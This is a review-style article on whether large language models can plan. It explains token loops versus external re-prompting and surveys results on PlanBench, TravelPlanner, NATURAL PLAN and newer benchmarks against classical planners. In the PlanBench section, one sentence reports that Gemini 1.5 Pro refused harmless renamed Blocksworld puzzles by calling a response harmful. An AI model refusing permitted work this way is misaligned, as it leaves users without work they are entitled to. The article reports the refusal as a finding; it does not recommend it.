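# Can large language models plan when asked for step-by-step plans, and does the ability depend on re-prompting?

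## Plans, forward passes and the two loops that feed output back

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Chat systems produce plans when asked, but researchers have argued for several years about what those plans show. Using *PlanBench*, a set of test tasks in the style of the automated planning community, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) found that language models fell well short. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The dispute is partly about test scores, but it also comes from the phrase "without re-prompting", which is easy to misread because a language model's output goes back into the model in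 more than one way.

### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token of the input into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for one position in the text. If h(n) is the vector after layer n, then

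h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output of layer n + feed-forward output of layer n

The attention part of each layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part transforms the vector at its own position. Each layer adds its results to the output of the layer below. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then draws a new token from that distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes.

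A forward pass is one run of this kind, from input text to a prediction of the next token. The model's layers run in sequence, because each layer builds on the result of the one before. The number of layers is the same for every input, whether a greeting or a hard planning problem, so any planning within a single forward pass has to fit into them. This depth also seems to change slowly between generations of models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation in the company's present frontier models, including its 2026 flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth.

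### The token loop

One forward pass produces one token. The software appends that token to the input and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the response ends. This cycle is the token loop. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, start from this loop to measure how much work a model can do without writing anything down. A plan of six short actions in English takes a few dozen tokens, and therefore a few dozen forward passes.

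The loop matters because in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, information moves only upward through the layers, even when attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the written token is the only thing that gets from the top layers back to the bottom. Once the network has used all its layers, it can build further on the result only by writing a token. Sheffield and colleagues list several research designs that remove this bottleneck by feeding the network's internal vectors back in place of tokens, so the loop would run without readable text.

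A model can also use the loop to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer and may be visible to the user or hidden. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) compares it to the memory of a recurrent network, with tokens holding partial sums, counters or flags that later steps read back in. In a planning problem, the equivalent would be a line such as "C is now on the table and the hand is empty".

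A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Earlier training rewards the model for producing text that resembles what people write, and reasoning training also rewards it for chains of thought that help solve difficult problems. Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single planning task. A user who sees only the final plan may be seeing the result of tens of thousands of forward passes.

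So ordinary generation already feeds output back, and a model runs many forward passes even without re-prompting. After a single prompt, it runs one pass for each token it writes, and each pass after the first takes in the text it has written so far.

The wording of papers can obscure this. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to give its complete solution "in a single pass". That solution is a high-level plan and a chain of tool calls, each with its arguments and a rationale, which the model writes in one uninterrupted response over many forward passes. The term "one-shot" is also ambiguous. Sun and colleagues use it for writing a whole plan in one go, while Valmeekam and colleagues use it for a prompt that contains one worked example.

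### The outer loop

In the outer loop, called external re-prompting, a program, tool or person sends the model's finished output back to it in a new prompt, often with feedback. The feedback may be an error message, the result of an action or just a request to try again.

Many agents (systems that let a model act through software or a robot) run on this loop. *As Expected?* (2026) calls the basic version a "reactive executor". At each step, the model receives the task, the latest observation and a record of what has happened so far, and returns one action. The program carries out the action, adds the outcome to the record and calls the model again. Twenty actions therefore take twenty calls, and each call runs its own token loop.

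Other papers use different names for much the same contrast. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, contrast "iterative backprompting" with a model that plans autonomously. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) borrows its terms from control engineering. An open-loop system receives one observation at the start and carries out a fixed sequence of actions, while a closed-loop system adjusts its next step to each new observation. "Open loop" here refers to the exchange between model and environment, and the token loop runs in both cases.

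The outer loop can re-prompt a model without adding outside information. In Tree of Thoughts, which *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes as an iterative prompting procedure, a search program prompts the model to propose several possible next steps, prompts it again to evaluate them, and returns to an earlier point when a branch fails. The model generates all the text, and the program only keeps track of the tree. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) likewise distinguishes revising a plan using external information from revising it after the model has reviewed its own output. A reasoning model can propose, evaluate and revise steps in a similar way within one response, without an external program. If re-prompting improves a plan, the gain may therefore come from the added information or only from the added computation, and an experiment that changes both at once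 cannot separate their effects.

### What counts as a plan

The research literature mostly defines a plan more narrowly than everyday speech, in which almost any list of intentions counts. A planning task consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before the action) and effects (what the action makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of these actions. It is valid if, beginning from the start state, each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

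The standard notation for such tasks is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the possible relationships and actions, and a task file lists the particular objects, the start state and the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues illustrate the notation with Blocksworld, a small world in which a hand moves blocks around on a table. Putting a block down looks roughly like this:

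```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The hand must be holding the block. Afterwards the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty.

Because the rules are explicit, a program called a verifier can check a plan by stepping through it. A verifier is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan. Corrêa and colleagues used one called VAL to check the models' answers and discarded every plan that failed. A verifier can also sit inside the outer loop, where the surrounding program asks the model for another answer each time the verifier rejects one. Scores from the two set-ups measure different things, because in the second the verifier helps produce the final answer.

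Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires one with the lowest total cost, which is the shortest plan when every action costs the same. Valmeekam and colleagues give an example in an updated version of their benchmark. A red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough: lift yellow off, put it down, pick up orange, and stack it on red. GPT-4 also took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table, which made six. The two extra actions were unnecessary, but the plan worked and the benchmark counted it as a success. Satisficing is also computationally much easier in Blocksworld, where *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) notes that finding a plan is tractable if it doesn't have to be the shortest.

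Each action in these tasks has one known outcome, so a plain list of actions is enough. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner may need a contingent plan, which branches on what is observed during execution, such as driving across a bridge if it is open and taking the ferry if it is closed. A model can write both branches in advance in a single response. An agent in an outer loop does not need the branches, because the model receives a report on the bridge before it has to write the next step. Success in such a loop is therefore weak evidence that the model could have laid out the alternatives in advance.

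### Three blocks

Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand moves one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Six actions solve the task.

| Step | Action | Why the rules allow it | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C has nothing on it and the hand is empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
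| 2 | Put C down | The hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B has nothing on it and the hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | C has nothing on it | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | A has nothing on it and the hand is empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | B has nothing on it | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists. C must come off A, B must go onto C, and A must go onto B. Each move takes two actions, lifting the block and setting it down.

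The goal has two parts, "A on B" and "B on C", and a planner that finishes one before starting on the other has to undo some of its work. If it begins with A on B, it clears C away, picks up A and stacks it on B, which takes four actions. To get B onto C, it must then take A off again, put it down, move B onto C and put A back, for ten actions in all. If it begins with B on C, it puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to take the whole pile apart to reach A. This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the early 1970s.

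Both ten-action plans are valid, so a satisficing test would accept them. A four-action plan that picks up B, stacks it on C, picks up A and stacks it on B looks plausible, but it fails at the third action because A is still at the bottom of the pile.

Suppose a language model writes the six-action plan. The good plan and the detour that puts A on B first are the same text up to "put C down, pick up". The next token names the block to pick up. The rules allow either A or B, and only the rest of the goal makes B the better choice. The work behind that choice could have happened in several places.

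The planning could have happened before the first token of the response, in the layers that process the problem. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) describes a six-layer network that does this on a small scale. Trained on 150,000 tree diagrams to find a path to a goal, the network starts at the goal and moves one level up the tree with each layer, so it can trace back at most five steps. In the blocks problem, the same kind of backward reasoning would run from "A goes on last" to "B must already be on C" to "C must come off A first". The result shows that a network can plan this way, but it is little evidence of what a general-purpose model does, because this network was built for one puzzle. Some of the planning could also happen in later forward passes, including the one that produces the token "B".

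The model could instead have worked the problem out in a chain of thought, trying A first, writing down that B was now covered, and starting again, or it could have followed a rule of thumb. Corrêa and colleagues found in the reasoning text of Gemini models that the usual method in Blocksworld was to put every block on the table and then build the goal. For Sussman's three blocks, this rule gives the optimal plan without any comparison of alternatives. GPT-4's two wasted moves with the red block also fit this rule. The puzzle is a standard textbook example, so a model may also have learned its solution from the training data. A correct answer to this one instance is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan.

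Or the first attempt may have failed. The model writes the four-action plan, a verifier finds that A is not free at step three, a program sends that message back, and the model's second response is correct. The model needed the verifier to solve the task, but the final text looks the same as if the model had solved it alone.

Whether the system produces plans that work is therefore a separate question from whether the network holds a plan before writing it. Checking the output can settle the first question, provided it is clear whether "the system" includes a verifier or other outside help. The second requires evidence from the network's internal activations. A system that pairs a model that guesses with a verifier that rejects bad guesses can produce working plans even if the network never held one in advance. A network can also hold a plan in advance that turns out to be wrong.

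## Plans and branching scenarios written in everyday language

The blocks problem has explicit rules, so a program can reject a bad plan. Most requests for plans, such as for a trip or a party, have no such rules. People judge those plans by whether the steps look sensible, and language models met that standard early.

### Household tasks

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, its programming relative Codex and several smaller models to write the steps for household tasks. Each prompt contained one example task with its steps, then the name of a new task such as "make breakfast". The team scored plans for 88 tasks in two ways. Ten annotators answered yes or no to whether the steps would complete the task. The team also tested whether each plan would run in VirtualHome, a simulated home that supports 42 basic actions such as "walk" and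 "open". A plan ran only if every step matched an allowed action on a known object and its preconditions held, such as the fridge being open before someone takes milk from it.

Annotators accepted 77.86% of the largest GPT-3's plans, against 70.05% of the plans that people had written for the same tasks, but only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans ran in the simulator. The human plans were sometimes incomplete because people had to write them in a graphical editor that restricted them to the simulator's vocabulary, while GPT-3 could write anything. Many of GPT-3's plans failed to run because of their wording, such as "open TV" where the simulator expected "switch on TV". The low executability score reflects both these wording failures and broken preconditions, so it overstates how often the plans themselves were unsound.

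Executability alone is also a poor measure. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 produced executable plans 39.40% of the time, about five times as often as GPT-3. Small models often did this by copying the example plan, which was for a different task.

Huang and colleagues then repaired the wording automatically. A second language model matched each step that GPT-3 proposed to the closest of 47,522 permitted steps, and the program added the permitted version to the prompt before GPT-3 wrote the next one. Executability rose to 73.05%, but the annotators' approval fell to 66.13%. The matching handled compound steps badly ("brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste") and ended some plans too early. GPT-3 received no information about the particular home in either version, so it wrote plans for a typical one.

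### Knowing the steps and fitting them together

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for results like these. They divide planning into two parts. The first is knowing which actions exist, what each requires and changes, the standard recipes, and which plans worked in the past. The second is assembling that knowledge into an executable plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. They accept that language models are a rich, if unreliable, source of planning knowledge, but deny that the models can do the assembly on their own.

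One of their examples is a wedding plan. A model can easily list a venue, a caterer, invitations and a photographer, and the list will suit almost any wedding. It may still fail for a particular couple, because the caterer is busy on the only Saturday when the venue is free, or because the deposit on the venue uses up the money for the photographer. The list doesn't show these problems, and a reader who doesn't intend to carry out the plan has no reason to notice them.

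Kambhampati and colleagues argue that many papers claiming planning ability for language models make the same mistake as this reader. They also mention a news story about mostly machine-written travel guidebooks that disappointed buyers who had expected usable plans. In their view, the reported successes come mainly from settings where fitting the steps together hardly matters. Some tasks have a single goal, and in some a wrong step does no lasting damage. In others, a person keeps correcting the plan through repeated prompts, or the model has already seen a nearly identical case. As evidence, they report that models guessed executable plans more often when their group removed the interactions between actions from its test problems.

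The objection is weaker when a task's constraints conflict in ways a standard recipe cannot settle and a program checks all of them, because general knowledge of the steps would not easily explain a high score. Travel planning is a convenient test because almost everyone knows what an itinerary looks like, and a database can supply the prices and timetables needed to check one.

### Trips and meetings

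*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test made up of 1,225 travel requests, each for a trip of three, five or seven days. A database of nearly four million records holds the flights, restaurants, attractions and lodgings. A valid plan must meet eight commonsense constraints, such as including accommodation for every night, as well as the traveller's own requirements, such as budget, cuisine and room type. Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, so every request is solvable.

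The benchmark has two modes. In one, the model searches the database through tools in an outer loop of up to 30 steps, then writes the plan. GPT-4-Turbo produced a fully valid plan for 0.6% of requests in this mode, and the other models produced none. Some of these failures had little to do with planning, as when an agent kept searching for flights in the wrong year. In the other mode, the prompt supplies the destinations and all the necessary information. GPT-4-Turbo, answering directly, succeeded on 4.4% of the 1,000 test requests in this mode.

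Its partial scores in this second mode were much higher. It satisfied 80.6% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all eight. Most of that gap follows from simple arithmetic, because eight independent checks that each succeed 80.6% of the time will all succeed about 18% of the time (0.806⁸ ≈ 0.18). The gap is therefore weaker support for Kambhampati's view than it appears.

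The scores on particular constraints are better evidence. GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction, and at least 99% of its plans took a reasonable route between cities. Only 25% to 37% stayed within budget, depending on the difficulty of the request, and 29% to 37% met their lodgings' minimum stays. Avoiding a repeated attraction depends only on what the model has already written, while staying within budget also depends on purchases that come later in the plan.

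*NATURAL PLAN*, by Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024), removes tools altogether. The prompt contains all the information and five solved examples, and the model answers once. The tasks are to order the cities of a trip, to meet as many friends as possible in one day, and to find a free slot in several people's calendars. One of the trips shows how the constraints interact:

- The trip lasts 14 days, with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik.
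- The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14.
- Direct flights connect only London with Bucharest and Reykjavik with London.

London has to come in the middle, although the request mentions it first, because it is the only link between the other two cities. Bucharest has to come last because of the meeting. The trip is therefore Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The three stays add up to 16 days in a 14-day trip, so the two travel days, 7 and 10, must each count for both cities.

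In 2024, all five models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same three tasks, also with one prompt and one answer.

| Task | Best score in 2024 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 34.8% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 98.4% | 5.3% |
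| Meeting planning | 47.0% (GPT-4) | 84.4% | 85.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 48.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 93.0% | 82.9% |

The old and new scores are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues required an exact match with a single reference plan on 1,000 or more problems per task. La Malfa and colleagues used three runs of 50 problems and used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to check whether each answer agreed with the reference. When GPT-5-mini graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the meeting score varied by 12 percentage points. But Gemini 3 Flash scored too far above the 2024 results for variation of that size to explain the difference.

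GPT-5.4's 5.3% on trips probably has more to do with how it counted travel days than with any inability to order cities. La Malfa and colleagues inspected the trip answers by hand and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted a travel day only for the city of departure. They attribute this to ambiguity in the benchmark, which is partly fair, but the numbers in the London problem only work if travel days count twice, and a planner that checked its totals could discover this. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) prints the reasoning of a model that did check. Given six stays in an 18-day trip, the model added them up to 23 days and considered whether some of them must overlap.

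La Malfa and colleagues also object that these tasks are closer to constraint satisfaction than to planning. The solver fills in a timetable, and no action changes which later actions are possible, as lifting a block does. A high score is therefore only a partial answer to Kambhampati's criticism. It shows that a model can reconcile demands that compete for the same days, which a generic plan for a European holiday wouldn't do.

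Scores on *TravelPlanner* have risen too, but in systems that do much more than prompt a model once. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the 180 validation requests using GPT-4o, in a pipeline that retrieves information, drafts a plan and then revises it up to eight times. *AutoRefine* (2026) passed 80.56% of 180 tasks with a stock of reusable skills, rules and helper agents, and 60.56% without the skills. These scores are far above GPT-4-Turbo's 4.4% and show what a well-built outer loop can achieve, but they don't measure how good a single response from a newer model would be.

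*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 800 travel tasks over an artificial but consistent database. Of these, 533 are solvable and 267 are impossible. Agents could make up to 15 counted tool calls, and fixed rules, rather than a language model, scored the results. The best of 15 agents, built on GPT-5.6, produced a fully valid trip for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. The comparison included no Claude models, and GPT-5.6 was its only closed frontier model, so we can infer little from the ranking about the state of the art beyond that one system.

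For most of the weaker agents, the breakdown matches what Kambhampati describes. DeepSeek V3.2 named only real flights, hotels and attractions in 94.6% of its trips, but only 14.1% of its trips were physically possible, with every visit within opening hours and enough time to get from one place to the next. GPT-5.6 scored 94.9% and 86.3% on the same two measures. It failed mostly on needs that the traveller had not stated, which it met in 46.3% of the tasks that had any. The benchmark gives each type of traveller, such as a family with children or a disabled person, a list of required facilities, and the agent has to book places that offer them. Missing one of these is a failure to anticipate what the traveller wants, but not obviously a failure to fit the steps together. On every other dimension, GPT-5.6 passed at least 86.7% of the time.

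*LiveGeo* (2026), which tests agents on geographic tasks, found that some recent models still judge whether a journey is feasible much better than they plan the route. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash were right about feasibility 97.1% of the time, but passed most checks on the route itself only about 19% to 21% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max combined good judgments of feasibility with better routes, so the gap has narrowed a good deal in some systems.

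### Plans that branch

*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) defines a contingent (branching) plan as a tree with actions at its nodes and observations on its edges. The tree solves the task only if it leads to the goal from every starting situation the planner considers possible.

Suppose a driver in town has to take medicine to a clinic across a river. The bridge may be open or closed, and a sign at a junction near the river shows which. A ferry leaves from a nearby pier, but only a shop in town sells tickets.

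1. Buy a ferry ticket in town.
2. Drive to the junction.
3. Read the sign.
4. If the bridge is open, drive across it to the clinic.
5. If the bridge is closed, drive to the pier, take the ferry and drive on to the clinic.

To check the plan, a reader has to compare its branches with everything the sign can show. The plan has branches for "open" and "closed", but it would need a third if the sign could also be unlit.

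Each branch must then work given the steps that lead to it. Boarding the ferry requires a ticket, which the driver gets in step 1. Without step 1, the plan reads just as well and still works when the bridge is open, but when the bridge is closed, the driver reaches the pier and can't board.

The plan must also not rely on a fact before the driver could know it. "If the bridge is closed, buy a ticket before leaving town" would save money on most days, but the driver learns about the bridge only at the junction. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) gives sensing actions their own preconditions. In this example, the driver must be at the junction to read the sign. In a valid plan, the driver can buy a ticket that may go unused, or return to town if the bridge is closed.

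Each additional yes-or-no observation can double the number of paths, so ten observations could produce 1,024 paths. Because of this growth, planning programs often avoid writing out the whole tree. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes the usual alternative, online replanning. The planner assumes values for unknown facts, makes a linear plan, follows it until an observation contradicts an assumption, and then plans again.

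A language model in an outer loop can work in much the same way. *Sequential Planning in Large Partially Observable Environments guided by LLMs* (2023) prompts the model for a plain list of actions and does not request branches. The prompt includes a record of earlier actions and what the agent observed after them.

Interactive fiction needs a full tree of storylines, because the player may choose any path. *WHAT-IF* (Huang, Martin and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes a system that turns a finished plot into a branching story through repeated calls to GPT-4. GPT-4 first summarises the plot as a series of decision points, each with the hero's situation, goal, actual decision and one alternative. It then writes a tailored prompt for each alternative, with five guiding questions about how the change would affect the main events. Another call answers that prompt with a new storyline. The program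 adds this storyline to the tree and repeats the process at the decision points it contains. A plot with n decision points ends up with 2ⁿ possible endings.

Much of the checking in the driver's plan corresponds to work that WHAT-IF's program does outside the model. The program stores the tree as a graph and supplies the events that led up to each branching point. It also leaves out of the guiding questions any major event that has already happened by that point, so that a new branch doesn't change earlier events. A model that wrote the whole tree in one response would have to keep track of this itself. When it started the second branch, the first would already be in its input, and it would have to treat the events of that first branch as if they hadn't happened.

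Huang, Martin and Callison-Burch compared their prompts with a simpler version on the plot of the film *Iron Man*. The simpler version treated every event as a possible decision, which produced choices such as "Stark decides to get ambushed by the Ten Rings". It also proposed decisions that made no sense for the character or only kept him out of the action, and some of its stories got stuck in the details of a single escape. These are the team's own observations about one film, without reader ratings or error rates, and GPT-4 had probably learned the plot in training. The simpler prompt also asked for one alternative storyline at a time, so the comparison is between two ways of making repeated calls to the model and does not test a tree written in a single response.

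There is little controlled evidence on that last ability. Researchers could test it by giving a model tasks like the driver's, asking for the complete tree in a single response, and checking every branch with a verifier. Having the same model then solve the same tasks one observation at a time would distinguish errors in individual steps from errors in keeping several possible futures apart. For wargame or policy-exercise scenarios, a program could check whether a branch contradicts its own earlier events or depends on information that a player doesn't yet have, but experts would still have to judge whether the events are plausible.

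## Plans that a program can check

In a formal planning task, a program called a verifier checks whether each plan works, so nobody has to judge whether it looks plausible. These tests have given the clearest evidence of whether language models can plan. Early results were poor, but some recent ones are much better.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

PlanBench includes tools for generating new tasks, but its best-known part is a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. These tasks are small. Most can be solved in eight steps or fewer, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), and none needs more than 16. Even so, GPT-3 failed every task with five blocks.

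The benchmark also contains a disguised copy of these tasks called Mystery Blocksworld, in which misleading words replace the names of the actions and relationships. The put-down action shown earlier might become something like this:

```
(:action greet
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (tall ?ob)
  :effect (and (green ?ob) (asleep ?ob) (sunny)
               (not (tall ?ob))))
```

Changing the names leaves the structure of the tasks the same. A planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so the change makes no difference to it. Fast Downward, a standard planner, solved every task in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second per task.

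The disguise made a large difference to language models' scores. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports scores for ten conventional models and two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The table gives some of the results, as the share of 600 tasks solved when the prompt had no worked example. The last column is for another version of the tasks, which uses random strings as names, and includes one figure from a later paper by the same group.

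| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |

GPT-4 solved one of 600 Mystery tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved none. Adding a worked example to the prompt helped a little, but no conventional model solved even 5% of the tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the Mystery prompts and instead returned messages saying that a response would be harmful.

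Valmeekam and colleagues inferred that conventional language models work by "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles their training data instead of working out a solution. On this account, a model does fairly well on ordinary Blocksworld because people have written a lot about stacking blocks, and it fails when a problem's wording no longer matches that writing.

Another possible explanation is that misleading names make a problem harder to read, so a model that can plan may still lose track of which word stands for which relationship. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by putting the dictionary in the prompt, so that GPT-4 could translate each Mystery task back into ordinary Blocksworld. Its score rose only to 10%, when it should have risen towards 35% if vocabulary had been the only obstacle. This result counts against the explanation, though GPT-4 still had to apply the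 dictionary to every fact and action while it planned.

A later experiment suggests that vocabulary does account for some of the failures. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates (the words for relationships such as "on" and "clear") a few at a time and left the rest of each task unchanged. The share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 67.5% with no predicates renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model still attempted a plan every time, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. The malformed actions look more like trouble with the notation than bad strategy.

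When a model's score drops after a task's familiar words are renamed, the cause is unclear. The model may have relied on a memorised procedure that no longer matched, or it may have misread the task. A high score after renaming is easier to interpret, because the model succeeded without the familiar words even though the task was harder to read. None of the conventional models of 2024 scored high after renaming.

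### The first reasoning models

o1-preview was the first model in these tests to get far without the familiar names. Its 53% on Mystery Blocksworld led Valmeekam and colleagues to describe it as an "approximate reasoner", unlike the models before it. It produced each plan in one response, after a hidden chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini then converted the answers into formal notation for the checker, which changed their format but was not meant to improve the plans.

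Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so o1's training data could have included it. To check, the group created the version with random strings. o1-preview solved 37% of these problems, and earlier models had solved none. Leakage may explain part of the fall from 53% on Mystery Blocksworld, but the random version also used a different prompt that gave the full rules in PDDL, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall is due to leakage.

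*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in Logistics, a domain in which vehicles deliver packages. The model o1-preview solved 94% of 200 ordinary tasks and 52% of a set in which the names had been changed.

Longer plans were a bigger problem, and accuracy began to fall on tasks that needed more than about ten steps. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, all requiring at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.63%, and most of these successes needed fewer than 28 steps. Unfamiliar words are unlikely to explain this decline, but a limit on computation may explain some of it. The number of hidden reasoning tokens levelled off as tasks got longer, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had restricted the preview version.

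They also took 100 of the small tasks and added a condition that made each goal impossible. o1-preview correctly identified 27 as unsolvable. It wrote a complete but invalid plan for 54 and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. On the version with random strings, it also wrongly labeled 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible.

Running a hundred tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost and guaranteed that its answers were correct.

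The strongest newer models solve nearly all the problems in parts of PlanBench. La Malfa and colleagues used four of its task sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and a renamed version of Logistics. Without an external planner, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97%. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, with large differences between the sets, and GPT-5.4 also did much worse alone than with a planner. High scores on a public benchmark from 2022 may partly reflect training on its contents, so newer and larger tasks give better evidence.

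### New tasks in eight domains

Corrêa and colleagues built such a test and report results for seven models in the May 2026 version of their paper. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks in each, with a range of sizes based on the competition's test set. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some tasks need plans of more than a thousand steps.

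Each model got one prompt and one attempt per task, with no tools. The prompt contained the domain and task files in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. A plan of any length counted if it passed VAL's validity check.

For comparison, the team ran three planning programs with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. These were LAMA, a common baseline in studies of language models, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. In a second round, the team replaced every action, relationship and object name with a random string.

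| Solver | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, solved 20 tasks, while GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement to GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning. GPT-5 also solved 152 tasks with random names, a far better result than any of the conventional models achieved on PlanBench's Mystery tasks, which are much smaller.

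Gemini's lead over the best planner is much less secure. It amounts to 11 tasks out of 360, and if each task is treated as an independent draw, the standard error of either total is about nine. It also depends on the choice of domains:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
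| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator carrying passengers) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles collecting data) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini solves 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner combined, but loses most of that lead in the other domains. A user who picked the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any language model did. These results support the claim in the paper's title that frontier models rival the best planners, but they don't show that the models are generally better.

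Differences between the domains help explain why the models did well in some and badly in others. Childsnack and Spanner consist largely of repeated patterns of action, so a model that works out how to make one sandwich or tighten one nut can reuse most of those steps for the rest. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one bad push can make the task unsolvable. In Rovers, the plan has to divide the work of collecting samples, taking photographs and transmitting data among several vehicles. Gemini solved about a third of the tasks in each of Sokoban and Rovers. The planners also found Sokoban hard, and none solved more than 22 tasks, but in Rovers LAMA solved 34 tasks to Gemini's 16.

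The longest valid plan in the study was GPT-5's 1,729-step plan for a Miconic task, over a hundred times the length of a typical PlanBench solution. An elevator that fetches its passengers one by one needs about four actions for each: go to the passenger's floor, let the passenger in, go to the destination, and let the passenger out. The largest tasks have 470 passengers, so repeating this routine would be enough to produce a plan of that length. GPT-5 had to track hundreds of people and floors without an error, which earlier models could not have done, but it may not have had to search much among alternatives.

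Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and on some tasks it reached its token limit. Meaningful names therefore seem to reduce how much reasoning the model needs. It may also have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens.

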